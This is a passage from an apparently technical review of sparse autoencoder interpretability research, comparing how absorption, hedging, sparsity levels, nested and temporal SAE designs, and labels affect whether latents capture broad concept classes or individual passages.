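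The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number the probe classified correctly. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider or sparser SAEs.

The score probably underestimates the problem, because it misses tokens where several latents share the absorbed direction and tokens where the broad latent still fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then attention has moved the first-letter information to a later token. Chanin and colleagues suggest replacing the deletion step with a measure of how much of the probe's direction each latent contributes. This would work in any layer but would still need the probe.

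Comparing each latent's encoder and decoder might reveal absorption without labels. Absorption typically leaves a mismatch between the two. In the example above, the "starts with S" latent has the encoder weights (1, −1) but the decoder direction (1, 0). But Chanin and colleagues only suggest this test, and they point out that a mismatch can have other causes. Even a reliable version would show only that a latent had exceptions, without identifying the class it was supposed to cover.

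### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Wider dictionaries have more absorption, but narrow ones have a different problem, as *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows. If an SAE has a latent for only one of two correlated features, it can lower its reconstruction error by mixing some of the missing feature into that latent.

In one of their toy models, the SAE has only one latent. A broad feature occurs alone on 30% of inputs and together with a narrow feature on another 10%, always at strength 1. If the latent points exactly along the broad feature, the average squared error is 0.1, all from the missing narrow feature. If the latent tilts towards the narrow feature until its cosine similarity is 0.96 with the broad feature and 0.29 with the narrow one, the error falls to about 0.07. This is the lowest error one latent can achieve, but the latent now mixes the two features.

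A stronger L1 penalty doesn't stop a latent from mixing two features when one implies the other, because the mixed latent fires no more often than the correct one. It also doesn't help when the two features tend not to occur together, and the latent then includes a negative amount of the missing feature. It can help when the features are only loosely correlated, because mixing them makes the latent fire on extra inputs.

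| | Splitting | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the broad class | Several narrower latents divide it up | Its latent is silent or weak on some members | Its latent also contains parts of correlated features |
| Main cause | More latents, stronger sparsity | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Dictionary size that makes it worse | Larger | Larger | Smaller |

Chanin and colleagues measured hedging without labels. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE, then trained it and a copy without the new latents on another 250 million tokens. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's direction should move away from that part. The score is how much the old latents' directions changed along the new latents' directions, beyond what random directions would give.

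On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much worse in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest size tested. In one case, the new latent and the old latent that changed most were closely related. The new one responded to style sheets in web pages, and the old one responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used to link style sheets and other files to a page. The score measures how much mixing there is, but a researcher has to inspect the latents to learn which features are involved. The extra training also takes a lot of compute.

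### When too few latents are active

A dictionary can be large enough and still hedge if too few of its latents may be active at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) demonstrated this with five artificial features, of which two were present on average. One feature was correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. Another SAE started at the correct solution with an L0 of 1.8, but training moved it away, and four of its latents took on part of the feature that was correlated with the others. When the correlations were negative, the latents took on a negative part of that feature instead.

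In a larger test with 50 features, an average of 11 were present at a time. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features, and the latents for the most common features were especially bad. With an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct. Errors from a low L0 were also harder to undo. An SAE whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 during training learned the right features, but one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 kept many wrong ones.

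At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary built from the true features had an error of 4.88. Researchers often compare SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations at a given L0, and here they would have rejected the correct dictionary on that basis.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also propose an indicator for choosing L0 without labels. They subtract the decoder's offset from each activation and take the dot product of the result with every latent's direction. Most features are absent from any given input, so in a good dictionary most products should be close to zero. If latents mix many features, more products are large. The indicator is the value that about half of the products exceed across all inputs, and lower is better. In the test with 50 features, it was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

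They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The indicator rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, which was also roughly where sparse probes did best on more than 100 labelled tasks. In layer 12 of Gemma, the best range was 200 to 250. Most public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so by this measure they are too sparse.

Agreement with labelled tests is good evidence for the indicator, but the indicator is more useful for ruling out a low L0 than for finding the best one, because in some SAEs it barely changed at high L0. It also requires training many SAEs, and an attempt to adjust L0 automatically during training needed a lot of tuning on real models. A simpler indicator, the average absolute cosine similarity between latents, gave broadly similar results.

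A dictionary may not have a single best L0. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed cleaner than at 200, while others seemed more mixed. In the absorption study, which used different SAEs, Chanin and colleagues found the best first-letter latents at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones. Latents for rare letters such as "z" did best at the lowest L0.

### Nested dictionaries

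Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, change the loss to discourage absorption. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, make each of the nested dictionaries reconstruct the activation on its own. Apart from any sparsity penalty and the term that keeps latents active, the loss is

L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from only the first m latents. The sizes m might be 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768.

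Suppose the smallest dictionary has a latent for "starts with S", and only a larger one adds a latent for "short". If the "starts with S" latent fires on "short", the smallest dictionary reconstructs (1, 1) as (1, 0), with an error of 1. If that latent stays silent, the error is 2. So absorption now adds 1 to the loss each time the word appears, even though the full dictionary reconstructs (1, 1) perfectly either way.

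Bussmann and colleagues' results largely match those in SAEBench, but an earlier post about the method, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*, reported mixed results on sparse probing.

However, the inner dictionaries are very narrow SAEs, so they hedge. The smallest dictionary in the example would do even better if its "starts with S" latent tilted slightly towards "short". In the hedging study, Chanin and colleagues conclude that Matryoshka SAEs "trade off absorption for hedging".

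Hedging adds a positive component of the narrow feature to the broad latent's encoder, and absorption adds a negative one. Chanin and colleagues therefore give the inner dictionaries adjustable weights in the loss, so that the two errors can partly cancel. In a toy model with one broad feature and three narrow ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary gave almost perfect latents. A weight of zero led to absorption, and a very large weight led to hedging.

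They also tried this on Gemma-2-2B, with five nested dictionaries and ten training runs for each setting. The best setting made each dictionary's weight about 0.75 times that of the next larger one, so the smallest had a weight of about 0.32. These SAEs did better on sparse probing and targeted probe perturbation than ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs, and absorption stayed low. Spurious correlation removal improved at higher weights, and the researchers could not explain why. They show that a single weight can't always cancel both errors for every feature.

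### Soft absorption in image models

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (June 2026), Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues tested whether newer SAEs keep broad and narrow concepts active together. They trained six types of SAE, each with about 6,100 latents, on activations from three vision models. For all but one type, they had to infer the hierarchy after training. They treated one latent as the parent of another if the parent was active in at least 90% of the cases where the child was, giving more weight to cases where the child fired strongly.

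Grandien and colleagues use tests that need no labels. One checks whether a parent feature fires at least as strongly as its child when both are active. Another checks whether a parent tends to fire more strongly when its strongest child does. If the parent fires more weakly as that child fires more strongly, they call it soft absorption. This resembles the partial absorption that Chanin and colleagues saw in toy models in 2024.

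The table gives results for CLIP, one of the three image models. Level 1 is the broadest.

| Type of SAE | Variance not explained | Latents in the hierarchy | Latents at level 3 or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 11.0% | 2,120 | 80 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 10.7% | 1,012 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 11.2% | 3,341 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE | 11.5% | 6,137 | 0 |
| MP-SAE | 6.1% | 0 | 0 |

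The nested-sparsity version has a single dictionary but must reconstruct each activation several times, first with the 64 strongest latents, then with 128, and so on. H-SAE has a fixed hierarchy in which each of 361 broad latents has 16 narrow ones below it. MP-SAE chooses latents one at a time, each to reconstruct what the earlier ones missed. It had by far the best reconstruction, but its related latents fired together so rarely that the method found no hierarchy. A sixth type, EWG-SAE, applies different sparsity penalties to different groups of latents and was no better than TopK.

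Both Matryoshka types generally did better than TopK on the tests of joint activity, and the nested-sparsity version did best. For instance, it placed chickens under birds, and roosters, hens and eggs under chickens. The nested-dictionary version learned mostly abstract latents, with no clear difference in breadth between parents and children. In H-SAE, parents and children fired together as intended, but many of the narrow latents had no clear meaning.

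Soft absorption remained in every type that had a hierarchy. On average, parents fired more strongly when their children fired, but in many groups of each type they fired more weakly. Some of these cases may be reasonable, since a picture can clearly show an egg without showing that it came from a chicken. The 90% rule removes most cases where the parent doesn't fire at all, so the study is a weak test of ordinary absorption.

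Label-free tests can also accept groups that people would not choose. One latent in CLIP's hierarchy covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards tables, probably because CLIP learned from captions and people use the word "pool" for all of them. When Grandien and colleagues applied their measure of breadth to ImageNet, a photo collection with a known hierarchy, the child category scored as more specific than its parent in 94% of pairs. The measure therefore works well on real categories, but confirming this required labels.

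### Three meanings of absorption

Researchers also disagree about what counts as absorption. In September 2026, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, distinguished three meanings:

- Subset skipping: a latent fails to fire on some members of its class, as "starts with S" does on "short".
- Per-sample firing: the latent for a narrow concept fails to fire on a particular input that contains it.
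- Structural absorption: the dictionary has a latent for a broad concept, such as fruit, in place of separate latents for apples, bananas and pears.

Structural absorption is almost the opposite of the "short" case, since the broad class survives and its members disappear. Zhang and colleagues derive when this saves the SAE more than it costs. In their model, each narrow concept is the shared broad direction plus a component of its own with length α. An input contains k of these concepts, and each active latent costs λ. With one latent per narrow concept, reconstruction is perfect and the total cost is λk. With a single broad latent, the SAE pays λ once but misses all k individual components, which adds an error of α²k. The broad latent is therefore cheaper when

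λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

For k = 3 and α² = 0.5, the threshold is 0.75. For k = 1, there is no threshold, because the narrow latent reconstructs better than the broad one without needing more active latents. This applies to first letters, since each token is only one word. So the theory predicts the loss of separate latents for apples and pears in a text about several fruits, but it gives no reason to keep a separate latent for "starts with S".

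Zhang and colleagues also argue that nesting lowers the threshold to α² if the smallest dictionary already contains the broad direction. In the example, the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.5. Matryoshka training could reduce subset skipping, but the lower threshold would make the SAE drop the details of narrow concepts more readily.

In all 30 settings with artificial data, the formula predicted the point at which the broad latent gave a lower loss, with an error of at most 15%. The evidence from a language model is weaker. The team preregistered a test on Pythia-160M, in which families with a higher predicted threshold should show less absorption. Passing required a correlation of −0.6 or lower, but the correlation was +0.41, largely because the measure depended on family size.

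They then developed another measure, based on how closely the latents' directions matched the broad concept compared with the narrow ones. On new families of words, the measure's correlations with the threshold were −0.61 and −0.91 in two layers. They fixed the measure before looking at these families, which makes the result more credible, but the result comes from one small model. The families come from WordNet, a database of words that people have sorted by meaning, so this test needs labels too.

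### How much the remedies recover

Matryoshka SAEs recover some broad classes. The SAEBench results and the gains from adjusting the weights both come from tests with labelled concepts. The adjusted SAEs beat both alternatives on several of these tests, which would be hard to explain if the method only exchanged one error for another. But hedging and soft absorption remain, and *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting doesn't ensure that the same useful features reappear across training runs or sparsity levels.

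Part of the benefit may also come from correcting an L0 that was too low. Their advantage in SAEBench often disappeared above an L0 of 200, which is close to the best value for Gemma-2-2B according to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's indicator. Nobody has shown that raising L0 alone would recover the same classes, and a higher L0 would make each activation harder to read because more latents would be active.

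Nesting probably helps common classes more than rare ones. A rare feature such as genetics would be unlikely to get one of the 128 latents in the smallest dictionary. If its latent first appears in the same larger dictionary as a latent for "allele", no smaller dictionary depends on the genetics latent, so the "allele" latent can absorb the genetics feature as it would in an ordinary SAE. The usual absorption test wouldn't reveal this because it uses first letters, which are among the most common classes in text.

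## Do signals from the order of text pick out events or classes?

Nested dictionaries change how an SAE divides up an activation, but the SAE still processes each token separately. The order of the text offers another signal that needs no labels. All the tokens in a genetics question share a subject, while first letters and parts of speech change from word to word. A latent that stays on from token to token is therefore more likely to mark what the passage is about. But it could mark either genetics (a class) or this particular question (an event), because both stay constant until the question ends.

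### Why an ordinary SAE ignores order

Ordinary SAEs treat the strengths on different tokens as independent because their loss is a sum with one term per token. *Priors in Time* derives this in terms of probability. Minimising squared error plus a sparsity penalty amounts to finding the most probable strengths under a prior, which is an assumption about which strengths are likely before one sees the activation. Penalties that add up over T tokens correspond to probabilities that multiply:

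P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λR(z₁)) × … × exp(−λR(z_T))

Here R is the sparsity penalty. Because the probabilities multiply across tokens, firing on "allele" does not make a genetics latent more likely to fire on the next token. The factors are also the same for every token, so the expected number of active latents is the same at the start of a text as at the end.

Real activations don't fit either assumption. In the language models tested, a weighted sum of the previous 500 activations accounted for up to 80% of the variance in the current one. The activations also occupied steadily more dimensions as the text went on.

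The prior doesn't prevent latents from persisting, though, because attention has already mixed earlier text into each activation. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* measures this persistence in ordinary SAEs. When a latent fires, the activation's component along that latent's direction is higher than usual, and the paper measures the fraction of this excess that remains after a given number of tokens. In continuous documents, some of the excess remained after 512 tokens. It disappeared much sooner in a control text that joined sentences from different documents. According to the fitted curves, a tenfold increase in distance cuts the excess by about half in continuous documents and by almost nine-tenths in the control.

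So ordinary SAEs receive information that lasts across a document, but their loss doesn't separate it from information about the current word. The three methods below try to separate the two.

### Temporal SAEs

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling et al., 2025) reserves the first 20% of latents for information that persists across tokens. These latents are trained to reconstruct the activation on their own, like the smallest dictionary in a Matryoshka SAE, and to have similar strengths on neighbouring tokens. The other 80% have no similarity constraint and help reconstruct what the reserved latents miss.

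Because latents that never change would satisfy a reward for similarity alone, the method uses a contrastive loss, which also rewards differences between unrelated tokens. Each batch contains N pairs of neighbouring tokens, mostly from different texts. For pair i, let zᵢ be the reserved latents' strengths on the second token and zᵢ′ their strengths on the first, and let s be cosine similarity. The loss is

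C = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(s(zᵢ, zᵢ′)) / Σⱼ exp(s(zᵢ, zⱼ′)) ] + the same term with the two tokens' roles swapped

The fraction is large when a token resembles its own neighbour more than it resembles other tokens' neighbours. Training minimises C plus two reconstruction errors, one for the reserved latents alone and one for the full dictionary.

Bhalla and colleagues trained these SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, with about 16,000 latents and an average of 20 active per token. The extra loss hardly affected reconstruction. On Gemma, explained variance was 0.75, compared with 0.76 for BatchTopK, and on Pythia it was 0.94, compared with 0.95. Interpretability scores were equal on Gemma and slightly lower on Pythia. Absorption of first letters was about the same as in a Matryoshka SAE.

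The reserved latents did change more smoothly from token to token. In one demonstration, Bhalla and colleagues joined a passage from Newton's *Principia*, a genetics exam question and part of the Bhagavad Gita. Different latents switched on for each text and stayed on, while the most active Matryoshka latents fluctuated throughout. In a similar demonstration, a few latents kept firing after the text switched to an unrelated subject, perhaps because the language model still held information about the earlier text.

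To find out what the latents represented, the researchers trained probes on questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Separate probes predicted each token's subject, the question it came from, and its part of speech. Temporal SAEs did clearly better than BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on both subject (a class) and question (an event), with little or no loss on part of speech.

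### An argument that the contrastive loss favours events

The contrastive loss has no information about subjects, so if a batch contains two genetics questions, the loss rewards the SAE for representing them differently. More generally, a loss that distinguishes a passage from the rest of the batch rewards whatever is unique to that passage. This argument comes from analyzing the formula, not from an experiment.

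Suppose, for example, that a batch has one pair of neighbouring tokens from each of the three exam questions used earlier, on pea plants, the Thirty Years' War and proteins. If the SAE has one reserved latent per question, each token has a similarity of 1 to its neighbour and 0 to tokens from the other questions, so its term in the loss is −log(e / (e + 2)), or about 0.55. If the SAE instead has one latent for genetics and one for history, tokens from the two genetics questions also have a similarity of 1 to each other, and their terms rise to −log(e / (2e + 1)), or about 0.86. The history question's term stays at 0.55, so the average loss is about 0.76, which is higher than with one latent per event.

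In a realistic batch, the loss discourages latents for common classes much more than latents for rare ones. For example, with 1,000 pairs from different passages, giving the passages about genetics identical strengths raises each one's loss term by about 0.002 if there are two such passages and by about 0.16 if there are 100.

It also depends on the temperature, a setting that divides every similarity before the exponential. The formula above omits it, which is equivalent to a temperature of 1. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, trained their own version of a Temporal SAE with a temperature of 0.1. At that value, one other genetics passage among 1,000 raises the term by about 0.67 instead of 0.002.

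A weakness of this argument is that the loss doesn't require latents that fire on only one passage, although it favours fine distinctions over broad ones. The roughly 3,300 reserved latents are too few for every training passage to have its own, but combinations of them can distinguish passages, and there are more than five million possible pairs. The pea-plant question might activate latents for genetics, plants and exam questions. Each marks a class and fires on many other passages, but together they identify the question.

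### What the probes show

If the contrastive loss favours events, it should help probes for question identity more than probes for subject. Bhalla and colleagues varied the method on Pythia and measured how the scores of probes with five latents changed:

| Change to the Temporal SAE | Subject | Question | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair each token with a random earlier one | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
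| Reserve 50% of latents instead of 20% | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| Reserve 10% of latents | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Reward similarity only, without the contrast | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

The first row is the best evidence for the argument. The random earlier token came from up to about 25 tokens back. Tokens that far apart share less grammar than neighbours, but they still share their subject and everything specific to their question. If the loss had mainly encouraged latents for subjects, the subject score should have risen. Instead it fell slightly, and the score for question identity rose by 0.11. Reserving more latents also helped with question identity much more than with subjects.

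The last row counts partly against the argument. Replacing the contrast with a plain penalty on differences between neighbours lowered the question score by 0.10, as the argument predicts, but it also lowered the subject score by 0.07. Pushing passages apart therefore seems to have helped the SAE represent subjects, probably because most pairs of passages in a batch have different subjects, so latents for subjects can tell most pairs apart. The plain penalty also produced less smooth latents, so it may just have been a weaker signal.

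These are small differences on one small model, and a change of 0.02 could be noise. The subject scores are also ambiguous. If tokens from one question appear in both the training and test data, a probe can get the subject right by recognising the question. Only a test on questions the probe has never seen rules this out. However, a probe with one to five latents has little capacity to memorise individual questions, so good subject scores with so few latents suggest that some of those latents mark classes.

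The question scores are ambiguous too. The SAEs were trained on the Pile, a large collection of general text, not on MMLU. If a latent follows one MMLU question, the SAE must have learned its direction from other texts, so the latent probably marks a narrow class or a mixture of topics that the question happens to match. The increase of 0.11 shows that the latents distinguish passages more finely, but not that any of them fires on a single passage.

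The latents' descriptions also suggest that they pick out classes. Bhalla and colleagues chose 30 latents for a steering experiment, with descriptions such as "medical case reports", "court case citations" and "patent descriptions", and most appear to come from the reserved group. But the researchers picked latents that had counterparts in other SAEs, which would favour recurring topics, and a description can be broader than what activates the latent.

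Two later studies retrained Temporal SAEs and found smaller benefits. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, the reserved latents on Gemma were again smoother than the rest, with a score of 0.10 against 0.15, where lower is smoother. On Pythia they were less smooth than the rest (0.18 against 0.11), whereas Bhalla and colleagues had found them smoother (0.09 against 0.17). The training settings differed, so this is not a strict replication.

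Wang and colleagues used a larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, and 2,048 scientific papers from eight fields. They found each paper's ten nearest neighbours by comparing average latent strengths. With BatchTopK, 66.7% of the neighbours came from the same field as the paper, and with the Temporal SAE, 67.8% did. When they predicted the field of newer papers from their nearest older ones, accuracy was 74.5% with BatchTopK and 74.4% with the Temporal SAE. The contrastive loss had almost no effect on classes here, although one might have expected it to harm them at a temperature of 0.1.

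### Splitting activations into predictable and novel parts

Temporal Feature Analysis, the method that *Priors in Time* introduces, has no loss term that pushes passages apart. It splits each activation in two:

x = D(z_p + z_n)

The predictable part, z_p, comes from an attention module that combines earlier activations in the text into a prediction of the current one. The current activation determines which earlier ones receive the most weight. The method subtracts this prediction from the current activation and passes the remainder to an ordinary SAE encoder, which produces the novel part, z_n. Both parts use the same dictionary D, but only the novel part has to be sparse. Training minimises the error of the combined reconstruction.

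The researchers trained it on a billion activations from Gemma-2-2B, and it explained about as much variance as BatchTopK. On similar text, *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* reports an explained variance of 0.62, against 0.73 for BatchTopK, after half as much training. The attention module added about a billion parameters. On Gemma, more than 3,600 entries were typically active per token, so the predictable part is much harder to read one latent at a time than an ordinary SAE's output.

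To test whether the two parts captured different timescales, the researchers used a Fourier transform to divide the activations into slow and fast changes with equal energy. They then compared which tokens each signal treated as similar, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Slow changes | Fast changes |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Novel part | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Standard SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |

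Standard SAEs mixed slowly changing and quickly changing information, with more of the quick kind, and the new method separated the two well. But the slowly changing information includes the subject, the style, the characters in a story and the current scene, so this result doesn't show whether the method picks out events or classes.

The researchers tested the method mainly on events, using 50 stories that GPT-5 wrote with clear boundaries between scenes. They subtracted each story's average from its latent strengths and measured the cosine similarity between pairs of tokens. For the predictable part, tokens in the same scene were much more similar than tokens in different scenes. For the novel part and for standard SAEs, similarity was low both within and between scenes. In longer stories, clustering the predictable part also grouped tokens into successive scenes, whereas clustering a standard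 SAE's latents tended to group occurrences of the same word.

This is good evidence that the predictable part follows events within a story. It provides little evidence about classes, because the test compares tokens only within one story. For example, if two stories each contain a quarrel, the test doesn't measure whether the quarrels get similar codes.

The test even slightly favors codes that ignore classes. Suppose the three exam questions are scenes of equal length. With one latent per question, the average similarity between questions is −0.5 after subtracting the mean. With one latent for genetics and one for history, it is −0.33, because the two genetics questions match perfectly. Tokens in the same question have a similarity of 1 under both codes, so the code that finds the class shows less contrast between scenes.

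Another experiment used a structure that existed only within one text. The researchers placed ordinary words such as "apple" and "car" at random on a small graph and gave Gemma a list of words from a 500-step walk along its connections. The model's predictions gradually came to follow the graph. In two-dimensional plots of the codes, only the predictable part clearly reproduced the graph's shape, so this part can evidently represent information specific to one text.

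The best evidence that these signals pick out classes comes from conversations. Across 1,000 chats between users and an AI assistant, a two-dimensional map of the predictable part separated the user's tokens from the assistant's much more clearly than maps of the other codes did. A speaker's role recurs across conversations, so it is a class. But most of these excerpts contained a single question followed by an answer, so the user's tokens usually came first. The same map also arranged tokens by their position in the text, so position may explain part of the separation.

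In this method, too, reconstruction can overwhelm the added structure. Early in training, the novel part contributed most of the reconstruction, because reconstructing an activation is easier than predicting it. Later, the predictable part normally contributed more. On Llama models, however, the novel part often became dominant again and left the predictable part useless, until the researchers replaced TopK with BatchTopK. Even with BatchTopK, the novel part came to dominate in a deeper layer of Llama.

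### Letting each latent learn its own timescale

Temporal SAEs and Temporal Feature Analysis both decide in advance which part of the code should carry lasting information. A Persistent SAE leaves this to training. Each latent j has a sparse strength aⱼ on the current token, as in BatchTopK, and a running state hⱼ that carries over from the previous token:

hⱼ(t) = λⱼ hⱼ(t − 1) + (1 − λⱼ) aⱼ(t)

The decoder rebuilds the activation from the states. Each latent learns its own coefficient λⱼ, between 0 and 0.999. If λⱼ is 0, the latent's state depends only on the current token. If λⱼ is 0.9 and the latent fires once with strength 1, its state is 0.1 on that token, then 0.09 and 0.081 on the next two tokens. If it keeps firing at strength 1, its state approaches 1. The loss is ordinary reconstruction error, so training raises λⱼ only when carrying the latent forward improves the reconstruction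 of later tokens.

Most latents learned short timescales. On Pythia, the median coefficient was about 0.13, so only about an eighth of a state remained after one token. Latents in the slowest 1% lasted longer. The slow latents shown for Gemma have coefficients of 0.77 to 0.92, so their state still halves every three to eight tokens. If such a latent follows a subject for hundreds of tokens, it must fire repeatedly.

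Explained variance was about the same as for BatchTopK, at 0.73 on Gemma, but about 560 states were active per token instead of 20. When the decoder could use only the 20 largest states, explained variance fell to 0.69, compared with 0.72 for BatchTopK.

The researchers then tested whether the slow latents followed exam subjects. They joined passages from different MMLU subjects and trained a linear probe to predict the subject at each token. They kept whole source documents out of the probe's training data, so it couldn't succeed by recognising passages. The scores below are AUROCs on Gemma, where 0.5 is chance:

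| Latents available to the probe | 1% of latents | All latents |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, random choice | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK averaged over time, random choice | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Persistent SAE, random choice | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Persistent SAE, slowest first | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The slowest 1% of latents (164) carried nearly all the subject information that the probe could find in the full Persistent SAE. They were chosen without labels but did nearly as well as latents chosen with subject labels. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that a signal from the order of text can pick out information about a class. The Persistent SAE's loss also contains no reward for making passages different. The same number of latents from the reserved group of a Temporal SAE did substantially worse, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the researchers drew those latents at random from the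 group, while they ranked the slow latents individually.

The second row of the table is a control that averages each latent's strength in an ordinary BatchTopK SAE over recent tokens, with λ fixed at 0.9. With all latents available, the probe scored 0.91, higher than with the Persistent SAE. This suggests that the ordinary latents already contained much of the information about subjects, but scattered across tokens. However, averaging made the reconstruction much worse, with an explained variance of 0.33 at best, and it didn't identify a small group of useful latents.

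A probe that combines 164 latents can also succeed when no single latent marks a subject. The descriptions of slow latents name recurring topics, such as weather and climate, high-performance cars and Banach spaces, but slow latents scored lower than fast ones on automated interpretability (0.79 versus 0.89 on Gemma).

Another experiment tested the latents one at a time. The researchers followed a passage with a new document on either the same subject or a different one. For each latent that fired in the passage, they compared its average activity in the two kinds of document. The latent was somewhat more active when the subject stayed the same. The difference was larger for the eight latents that most often fired near it in other text, and lasted for up to 256 tokens. Randomly chosen latents with similar timescales and firing rates showed no difference.

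A latent tied only to the first passage would have been equally active in both new documents, so this result counts against the idea that lasting latents mark only events. But the effect was small for individual latents, and subject information seems to be spread over groups of them. The language model could also attend to the first passage while processing the second, since they shared a context, and this may have made related content in the second passage stand out more than it would have alone.

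### Working with whole passages

All three methods rest on the assumption that lasting information shows up in some form at each token. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, question the stronger assumption behind Temporal SAEs, that a latent for a concept has similar strengths on neighbouring tokens. They observe that such latents commonly fire at scattered positions. The Persistent SAE results agree with this. Before averaging, slow latents changed more in strength from token to token than ordinary latents did, and fired more often than expected on punctuation and conjunctions.

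Der and colleagues therefore average the activations over a whole turn of a conversation and train an ordinary SAE on the averages. Details that vary between tokens mostly cancel, while anything constant remains. In one example, an assistant wrongly said that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The SAE trained on averages had an active latent for incorrect answers to such puzzles, but the SAE trained on individual tokens had only latents for digits and numerical reasoning. This example suggests that the latent represents a class, though a narrow one. Averaging alone doesn't separate classes from events, since anything specific to a turn and constant within it also remains.

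Wang and colleagues tested both averaging and a method that relies more on the order of text. They divided documents into chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and trained two main types of SAE on the chunks' average activations. Mean-Chunk SAEs reconstruct a chunk's own average, while Cross-Chunk SAEs use it to predict the average of a neighbouring chunk in the same document. The language model processes the two chunks separately, so the text of one doesn't affect the activations of the other.

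Cross-Chunk uses the order of text, as the contrastive loss does, but does not push passages apart. A latent for one document improves predictions only within that document, while a latent for genetics improves them in every genetics text. By the earlier argument about how much error a missing feature causes, training on prediction error should therefore favour classes that recur often. The contrastive loss favours features that few other passages in the batch share.

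The results fit this account fairly well. In the test with scientific papers, 70.6% of Cross-Chunk's nearest neighbours came from the same field, compared with 67.8% for the Temporal SAE. Cross-Chunk also predicted the field of newer papers more accurately, at 77.4% against 74.4%. Mean-Chunk did no better than BatchTopK on either measure, so averaging alone doesn't explain the improvement.

But Cross-Chunk also did better at recognising individual documents. The task was to match a chunk to another from the same document, among 749 candidates, when the two shared few words. Cross-Chunk ranked the right chunk in its top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the Temporal SAE. Information about a document and about its field seem to improve together, even without a loss that rewards differences. This may be partly because knowing the field rules out most of the candidates.

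Wang and colleagues also checked how many latents recur across documents. They sampled 1,000 latents from each SAE and gave a language model ten passages, each from a different document, on which a latent fired strongly. The latent passed if at least six passages shared a concept that surface features such as a fixed phrase couldn't explain. The pass rate was 34.8% for Mean-Chunk, 17.2% for BatchTopK and 16.8% for the Temporal SAE. The contrastive loss therefore didn't increase the share of latents that mark meaningful classes across the whole dictionary, though a change within the reserved 20% would be hard to see in this sample.

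The census shows whether the passages that activate a latent have something in common, but not whether the latent fires on the rest of the class. A separate test checked this for backtracking, where the text switches from one plan to another. After the researchers removed words such as "wait" but kept the change of plan, the best Mean-Chunk latent still detected 66% of the passages. The best latents from BatchTopK and the Temporal SAE detected less than 5%, apparently because they had learned the usual wording.

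### An experiment that would decide

None of these results shows whether a single reserved latent in a Temporal SAE marks a class or something narrower. The way to find out is to hold out whole passages and test whether the same latent fires on new members of the class:

1. Collect many passages on each of several subjects, all in the same format. Some should come from the SAE's training text and the rest from documents it has never processed.
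2. Run each passage through the language model separately, so that attention can't carry information between them.
3. Using only the passages from the training text, choose the reserved latent that best identifies each subject, and fix the strength at which it counts as active.
4. Measure how often that latent fires on the unseen passages about its own subject and about the others.

The first step matters because a latent can become tied to a passage only if the SAE has trained on that passage. If the researchers used only new passages, as in the MMLU tests, they could miss such latents.

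A latent for genetics should fire about as often on unseen genetics passages as on familiar ones, while an event latent should fire on one familiar passage and no unseen ones. A latent for plant breeding would fall in between, and distinguishing it from an event latent would require enough unseen passages to include several on plant breeding.

To attribute the result to the contrastive loss, researchers would also need to train a second SAE that differs only in never contrasting two passages in a batch that share a subject, such as genetics. If its latents fired on more of the unseen genetics passages than the first SAE's did, the likely cause would be that the first SAE's loss pushes related passages apart. However, the second SAE would not be label-free, because training it would require knowing which passages share a subject.

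## What do labels add, and what do they cost?

Knowing which passages share a subject is a weak form of supervision. In order of increasing supervision, researchers have also tried choosing which text to train on, picking latents after training, adding concepts to the training loss, and fixing the whole set of concepts in advance. Labels make a known concept much easier to find in an SAE, but a simple classifier trained on the same labels usually detects the concept at least as well.

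### Choosing the training text

The lightest form of guidance is to train on text from one domain. Someone chooses the domain, such as biology textbooks, but nobody labels individual passages. The domain's features are then present on a larger share of tokens, so leaving them out adds more reconstruction error. In the earlier example, leaving out a genetics feature present on 0.1% of tokens added 0.004 to the error. If the feature is present on 5% of the tokens in biology textbooks, leaving it out adds 0.2.

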